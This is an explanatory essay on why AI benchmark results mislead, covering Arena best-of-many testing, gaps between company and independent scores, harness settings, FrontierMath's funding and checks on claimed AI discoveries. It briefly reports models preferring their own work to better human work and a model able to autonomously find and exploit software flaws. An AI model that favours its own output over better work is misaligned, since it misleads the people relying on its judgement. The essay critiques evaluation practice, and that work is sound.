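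Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the remark alongside another case, OpenAI's use of FrontierMath to advertise its o3 model after secretly funding the benchmark. LeCun had left Meta by then and gave no details, so it's hard to say how much of the Llama 4 table he meant. But using different models for different benchmarks can make a table misleading even when every score in it is real. Suppose one version of a model scores 80% on coding and 60% on maths, and another scores 60% and 80%. A table that takes the better score on each test shows 80% on both, though neither version achieved that.

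### The best of 27

About three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported a larger problem with the Arena. The paper studied two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers, and found that companies could test several versions of a model under false names and publish only the score of the one they liked. Between January and March 2025, Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard and Meta had 27, plus 16 on the image leaderboard. The paper found none from academic labs. Its conference version adds, without naming the company, that one public model took second place after the 27 tests.

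Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which builds AI models that compete on the Arena. They disclosed this, and said they started investigating the Arena after noticing that it showed their model to voters less often than rivals' models.

Testing many versions raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Each version's score is its true strength plus some luck, and the company publishes the luckiest. For n equal versions, the expected result is

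published score = true score + m(n) × standard error

where m(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard errors. For 27 draws it is about 2.0. If the standard error is 10 points, Meta's best version should therefore score about 20 points too high.

| Equal versions tested | Expected excess, standard error of 10 | Expected excess, standard error of 5 |
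|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model because it corresponds to about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Going from one version to ten adds 15 points, and going from ten to 27 adds five more.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives two different sizes for it. According to a summary, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, 20 versions raise it by about 50. Both increases are well above the figures for equally good versions because the simulated versions differed in quality, and the size of the increase depends on how much they differ.

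"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the real Arena, which is better evidence. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, without telling the organisers, and got scores of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two copies. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time, in the first case purely by luck.

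### Luck fades, but tuning doesn't

The Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits noise when it chooses the best of many scores.

The Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. It calculated a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said that the spread in the researchers' simulation was arbitrary. The table above gives the same 11 points for 50 versions if the standard error is five. So the two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than their exchange suggests. Luck adds perhaps 10 to 20 points, depending on the number of votes, and an estimate of 100 is far too high.

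The effect of luck also fades as new people vote, since they have no reason to favour the version that happened to do well before. Suppose a model enters the leaderboard 20 points too high after 1,200 votes. If the Arena adds 2,000 new votes and counts all 3,200 equally, the expected excess falls to 7.5 points, or to zero if it counts only the new votes.

Fresh votes can't remove the effect of tuning a model to please voters. If one of the 27 versions is more charming, new voters will prefer it too, and its score will stay high. The Arena considers this a good thing because it helps companies find their best models. That seems right for someone who wants a pleasant chatbot. The score is less useful to someone who wants a model for accounting, and useless if the company releases a different version from the one it tuned for voters, as Meta did.

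Singh and colleagues tried to measure how far such tuning can go. They trained a small model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its scores on the exam questions in MMLU did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). The Arena objected that an AI model, not people, had judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the result was weak evidence about real votes. The researchers noted that rankings on Arena-Hard closely match the Arena's own. Arena data probably helps companies climb the leaderboard, but the size of the gain among human voters is uncertain.

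The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The Arena denied favouring anyone, saying that any provider could test as many versions as its system had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine of Cohere's own models before release.

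The Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that companies tested privately gets only a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted since its release, which reduces the effect of luck. A company that wants a model on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and the Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. This second rule guards against a repeat of Maverick, but only if someone notices the difference.

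But companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw the ones whose results they don't like. Singh and colleagues had wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of versions at a time, such as three. Without those rules, readers can't know how many versions a company tested before one reached the top of the Arena. It is safest to ignore a preliminary lead of 20 points or less, and to check that the model's full name on the leaderboard matches the one on sale.

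### How common weak reporting is

Most launches get much less scrutiny than Llama 4 did. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers had rerun the comparison models under one setup for eight of the reports. Twenty-two reports contained comparison scores copied from other reports, and eight included a test by a third party. Only four mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread between runs, and none of those dated from 2024 or later, so readers usually can't tell whether a small improvement came from a better method or a lucky run.

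In Türkoğlu's study, two language models read and coded every report, and a third settled disagreements. A script checked that their quotations were genuine, but no person had checked their judgements. The first two models agreed fairly well on the counts given here. The sample leaves out models without a linked paper, which are the worst documented, so reporting on open-weight models is probably worse than the study found. It also leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT, so the study doesn't show whether the largest companies do better.

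Some copying of scores is unavoidable because a team can't always run a competitor's model, but reports could at least mark which scores are copied. Even a fairly small company can sometimes rerun every comparison itself, as the French company Mistral did for its Mistral 7B model in 2023.

### Safety tests in system cards

System cards have tables too, and in those a company may prefer a low score. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how companies reported tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what outside experts need to know about such a test.

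Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, at least in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing fully how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, and saying what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19.

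All three reports came out before the checklist did, so the companies hadn't broken any promises. The researchers chose these reports because they were unusually detailed, and some other companies had published no report at all for their best models. McCaslin helped write STREAM, so it isn't surprising that the study found the missing items important, but the o3 report shows why they can be important.

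OpenAI used a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested that the new model was no more capable. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find all the correct answers. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real increase in a dangerous ability.

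Google's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests, but it included no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison was a little unfair to the humans, who had taken the harder format of the test. Even so, a reader of Google's table alone would have seen routine progress, without learning that the model was performing at about expert level.

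## Checking a company's score against an outside test

When an independent group runs the same benchmark on a company's model, outsiders can see how much its score differs from the company's. The two scores are usually close on simple tests. Larger gaps are common on complicated tests, often because the group and the company used different settings or different versions of the model.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

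Epoch AI compared company scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Company's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
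| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

For each model, Epoch divided the difference by its own standard error. GPT-5's difference of 1.2 points was 0.55 standard errors, and a difference normally has to reach 1.96 to count as statistically significant. None of the eight models had a difference above 1.0, not even Maverick, which Meta had entered in the Arena in a different version from the one it released.

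A single comparison like this is a weak test. If a company had inflated its score by five points, Epoch would fail to find a significant difference 54% of the time, assuming a standard error of 2.7, about the average in the table.

The eight results together are much more informative. Company scores were 0.7 points higher than the outside scores on average, with a 95% interval from about −1.2 to +2.5. If all eight companies had added five points, there would have been less than a 1% chance of finding no significant difference for any of them. So the companies did not generally inflate their scores by that much on this benchmark, although a point or two is still possible. The interval is approximate. It leaves out random variation in the companies' own runs, which would widen it, but it also ignores that both sides asked the same questions, which would narrow it.

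Because Epoch AI compared only one model per developer, it also left out a larger gap it had found itself. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points. Epoch thinks the two tests used different settings, but says the exact cause is hard to find because developers often don't publish their prompt or temperature (how randomly the model chooses words).

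### A larger gap across 15 benchmarks

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Sam Donahue, a fellow in an AI safety research programme, collected 194 pairs of company and independent scores, each pair for the same model and benchmark. The company's score was 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55.

The project's methodology page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, seems to contradict this. It gives the example of the Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash, which has a company score of 83.7% and an independent score of 83.5%. It calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average bias, which can't be right if the average is 5.0. But the example comes from GPQA Diamond, where Epoch also found small gaps, so the gap may be typical of that benchmark.

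The two numbers could also be consistent if most gaps are small and a few are very large, and Donahue describes the gaps as skewed in that direction. If three quarters of the pairs had a gap of 0.2 points and the rest had a gap of about 19, the average would be 5.0. Subtracting five points from every company score would then overcorrect most scores and undercorrect the rest. The median gap would be more useful to readers than the average.

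There are other reasons to treat the 5.0 as a rough estimate. Donahue used an AI model to match the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and to help judge whether two tests had used the same method. In his own audit, he found 27 problems with the methodology, including a bias towards reasoning models. The 194 pairs also come from only 15 benchmarks, and pairs that share a benchmark or a developer are likely to have similar errors, so the interval may understate the true uncertainty.

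Donahue found no clear difference in how much American and Chinese companies exaggerate. The p-value for the comparison is 0.29 on his home page and 0.13 in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026), both too high to show a difference.

A five-point bias would still matter to anyone comparing the two countries. Donahue puts the American lead at between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the measure. Comparing a Chinese company's own score with an independent score for an American model could therefore hide most or all of that lead.

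Epoch's result and Donahue's are compatible because GPQA Diamond is unusually easy to repeat. The model reads a question and picks one of four answers. In other tests it has to use tools, write software or talk to a simulated customer, which gives the company and the outside tester many more chances to run the test differently.

### What running the test again can't detect

If a company has trained its model on a benchmark's questions, an outsider who runs the same benchmark will get the same inflated score.

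Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for this kind of gaming. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

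They then estimated each model's capability twice. One estimate used nine benchmarks that companies had a reason to optimise for, because at least one of eight big developers had published a score on each. The other used ten benchmarks on which none of the eight had reported a score. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.

Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that companies reported. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals about two and a half months of progress. When the researchers split the benchmarks at random, they got a difference at least that large about 22% of the time on average, so the result was not statistically significant.

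This is decent evidence against massive gaming, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest amount. Google DeepMind funded the work and employed two of the five authors. The code is public, so others can check the calculation.

The choice of benchmarks may distort comparisons more than any individual score does. According to the blog Live in the Future, the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to be two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks in its own technical report. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the lag at eight months, using benchmarks it had fixed in advance. Two of these were holdout sets, meaning test questions kept from the company so that it couldn't prepare its model for them.

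DeepSeek could have reported every score correctly and still looked six months closer to the frontier than it did in CAISI's test. But the blog's conclusion that company scores exaggerate China's position by a factor of four goes too far, because the two sets of benchmarks measured different skills and an American agency isn't a neutral judge of a Chinese rival.

### How settings change a score

People who run GPQA Diamond use different prompts and temperatures. Epoch AI tried several combinations with one of OpenAI's open-weight models and got averages from 74% to 80%. That range is no wider than chance would produce on the test's 198 questions. Other benchmarks are much more sensitive to these choices.

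| Benchmark | Model | What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | GPT-5 | Harness | Up to 11 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | Harness | Up to 15 points |
| tau-bench (simulated customer service) | A MiniMax model | The interface used to reach the model | 23 points, according to MiniMax |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two memory settings | From 13.3% to 38.3% |
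| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Harness | From 62.7% to 98.6% |

The last two rows come from a dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test, which surprised OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record got too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

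OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old material, as the model does in ChatGPT. Sol's score on the public games almost tripled, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, the organisers, ARC Prize, replied that they avoid company-specific settings in official scores to keep the comparison fair.

A common harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but customers use ChatGPT with its memory switched on, so the common harness can badly understate the performance they will get. ARC Prize accepted this in September. In its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives results from both a standard harness and one that uses the company's own memory features, and promises to keep reporting both. With the company's features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best score in the standard harness.

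Many news stories then compared Astra's best score, 99.9%, with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. The model had improved a great deal, but readers saw an even bigger jump because Sol's score had been artificially low.

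An outsider's test can also go wrong. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and Epoch found that some hosting companies cut off answers early or returned errors when they were busy. In its experiment, Epoch retried failed questions up to three times and then marked them wrong. One host ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts did noticeably worse with newer models, which are the ones people most want to test quickly. A disappointing outside score in the first week may therefore reflect hosting problems more than the model's ability.

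Strict marking can cause errors too. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's tests, below the 25% expected from random guessing. It often gave its answer in the wrong format, and Epoch gave those answers no credit.

Companies have technical trouble as well. OpenAI ran its o3 model on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems and would have failed the other 23, its full score would be about 67%, so the company's score could be three points higher than an outside tester's without any dishonesty.

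Before treating a gap between the two scores as evidence of exaggeration, a reader should check that both tests used the same versions of the model and benchmark, with similar tools, effort and number of attempts. The reader should then check whether any remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. If each score has a standard error of three points, chance alone could explain a gap of up to about eight points.

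### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, when no model could solve more than about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored 25.2%.

The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Many had thought only Epoch would use their problems. In January, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

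Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out Epoch's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and the solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

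Under the contract, Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. Epoch asked before the benchmark's launch in November and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but Epoch had not done so consistently, and it admitted it should have been more open.

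The secrecy mattered because people had judged o3's score as if OpenAI had no access to FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally, and outsiders couldn't check whether it had. Even without training on the problems, a company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can keep the version of its model that happens to do best. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

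OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it and published its result on 18 April: about 10%.

A difference of 15 points is too large to be due to luck. FrontierMath's main set has 290 problems, so a score of 10% has a standard error of less than two points. The main explanation is probably computing power. When OpenAI announced the score in December, its research chief, Mark Chen, said the company was getting over 25% internally, "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which means letting the model do far more work on each problem. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, concluded that the 25% was likely an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. It also noted that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure.

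So OpenAI had given careful listeners a clue, but its headline score came from a version of o3 that customers never got. Readers in December could have asked how much computing that version had used and whether the product would use as much. Anyone who took the 25% as a forecast of the April product was wrong by a factor of 2.5. The product's score of 10% was still about five times the best score before o3.

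Epoch's result is also mild evidence that OpenAI had not trained o3 on the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems, and a model that had memorised them would probably have solved far more than a tenth of the test. The result doesn't settle whether OpenAI trained the December version on the answers, because outsiders never tested that version.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later provided a more direct check by comparing how GPT-5.4 Pro, a newer OpenAI model, did on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on problems whose solutions it didn't have. Tier 4 is FrontierMath's hardest level.

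| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have scored higher in the middle column at both levels. It scored higher there on Tiers 1 to 3 but lower on Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The holdout set is too small to detect subtle cheating, though. For Tiers 1 to 3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so a gap would have to be roughly 15 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI also had the text of all 290 problems in those tiers, and could have paid mathematicians to solve the 53 in the holdout set, although that would have taken a lot of work.

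Small sets of problems generally produce noisy results, and even identical scores can involve a fair amount of luck. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch's own harness. Together, the two runs solved eight different problems.

OpenAI's December announcement of o3's score was premature, but models soon passed that score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, reporting on Epoch's April results, noted that newer OpenAI models already outperformed o3. By September 2026, the best score had reached 94%.

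### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Accurate scores can still be a poor guide to how useful a model is. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the same method as Ho and colleagues. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the two models had different strengths despite their similar totals. Astra set a record of 170 on the maths part of the index, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

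Epoch then tested six of the models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find background information and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. At that point, the two models were about equally good on both the index and the work test.

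The two measures no longer agreed in November, after both companies had released new versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models were roughly level on the index. None of the six models Hong tested met, on any task, the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

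In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Benchmarks with a single correct answer can easily miss these weaknesses because they don't require a model to decide which question is worth asking.

Epoch's test also has limits. In October it had 11 tasks, so going from complete failure to complete success on one would raise a model's average by nine points. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, and they may have been strict because the software could replace them. That could lower every model's score, but it wouldn't easily explain why one did so much better than another. The index alone would have given a customer who wanted help with similar research no reason to prefer Fable 5.2.

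## Handling claims that outsiders cannot test themselves

Outsiders can often check what an unreleased model produced, even though they can't run the model themselves. A correct answer is usually much easier to check than to find, so it helps to ask how much work it would take to check the claimed result without the model.

| Claim | What a check requires | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude worked out where the seeds of US cryptography standards came from | A short program | Any competent programmer |
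| OpenAI's AI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | A computer for the logic, experts for the meaning | A few specialists, over several weeks |
| Claude agents found an enzyme system on their own | The prompts and logs of the search | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release | The model, or details of security holes that nobody has fixed | Anthropic and those it gives access |

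A headline such as "AI solves old mystery by itself" makes three claims: the result is right, the AI found it alone, and the result is new. Some of these can be much harder to check than others. A computer may confirm the result in minutes, but no one can tell how much people helped without the company's logs. Whether the result is new depends on what everyone else had already found, including work they haven't published.

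### The cryptography seeds

Many websites and devices prove their identity using elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve was generated from a seed, a 160-bit string that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had searched for seeds that gave curves with a secret weakness. According to the best-known story, retold in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), an NSA employee made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty of about $12,000 for working out where the seeds came from, tripled if the winner gave it to charity (*Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

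Claude's answer, which Anthropic published in October 2026, was that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the procedure to check this. If the generator starts from 14:50:08 UTC on 30 August 1997, for example, the 2,688th seed tried is the published seed for the curve P-384.

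A wrong theory is very unlikely to produce that match by luck. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and the published seeds all turned up within the first 7,026 tries, so there are about 4 × 10¹¹ candidates among 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) possible seeds. The chance of hitting a particular seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶, and the same procedure produced several of the published seeds.

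The answer also makes a backdoor much less plausible. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant one that required about 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years, it would have had barely 2³⁰, about a trillion times fewer. The procedure gives roughly twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, which remains unexplained.

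So the result is right, and it is almost certainly new, because nobody had claimed the bounty in three years. Valsorda's program can't show how much Claude did alone, because it would work equally well if a person had found the answer over six months. It also can't show how many other old puzzles Anthropic's staff had tried without success. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee gave the problem to an internal Claude model without mentioning the joke theory, and that it took less than 30 minutes. Those details come from Anthropic, so a reporter should attribute them to the company while stating the answer itself as fact.

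### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

When a proof passes the check in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, readers can rely on the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the one announced.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. It gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. An expert would notice this at once, but for harder theorems the definitions alone can run to thousands of lines.

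In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. A reader who assumed that Lean code meant a computer had checked the main result would have been wrong about one in eight of the papers with code, although the main results may well be right.

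Running a check can also take more computing power than a laptop has. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. The author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine. Other reviewers would do well to withhold comment until they can run the check themselves.

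The most thorough review so far concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI announced an AI proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and gave the material to five outside experts. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

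By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had concluded that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on. The result was right and important, but the computer check alone had not established what OpenAI announced. A physicist who read only the announcement would also have underestimated how much other people had contributed.

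The review's drawback was that the experts kept the proof to themselves while they worked. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, describes weeks of frustration among mathematicians before publication began on 10 November, with part of the material still missing. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, but says the profession should set the rules. In the meantime, it has released everything it had from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed and listing the known problems. This seems the better arrangement, because other experts can start work and reporters can see that the material is still unchecked.

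### The enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" something unusual in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Claude had noticed the gene for an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA beside a long row of repeated sequences. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now used for gene editing, as a similar row of repeats.

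Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares Anthropic's accounts of how much people helped, which differ slightly. The announcement limited the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to the technical report, about 950 agents searched for some 21 hours without human intervention. In a second phase, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

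These accounts can all be true if Claude spotted the repeats and people then directed the study of them. People had also chosen the family of enzymes to search. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* cites transcripts of Claude's sessions, and signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, as evidence that Claude spotted the repeats. All six authors work for Anthropic. To judge the claim properly, outsiders would need the complete transcripts, including those of any earlier searches that found nothing.

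The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reported the doubts of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. He said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team had published none of this, but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. He worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

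According to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

The match with Mestre's work is weak evidence of a leak. Claude could have found the repeats without help, since they are in the DNA and Mestre's team had found them by looking. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, also said that many people in the field knew about such systems. An auditor with access to Anthropic's training data could check for a leak directly, for example by searching for "jumbotrons", the name Mestre's team gave the enzymes.

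The dispute makes the finding more likely to be correct, because two groups say they saw the same pattern. It also shows why the word "new" needs to be used carefully. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier published work on the system, but Mestre said his team already knew of the pattern, so "previously unpublished" would be an accurate description, unlike "previously unknown."

A correct and new finding isn't necessarily important, either. According to Anthropic's report, nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review).

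A similar dispute arose in mathematics the same month. OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It said 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working privately on closely related problems for about a year, with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), OpenAI said it started on 1 September, two days before Buckmaster contacted the company, but after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the famous prize problems.

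Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* that Buckmaster has asked whether private Codex sessions influenced OpenAI's proof. The proof came with a Lean version, but as the mathematician Olga Holtz pointed out in a post that Torres quotes, Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". OpenAI's logs could show when its agents started and what they had read, but not how much the rumour had helped. It probably did help, since a team that hears a problem has been solved knows that the effort is worth making.

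### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's later post *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the launch showed that the model could "autonomously find and exploit vulnerabilities". Anthropic feared misuse, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, and gave defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing.

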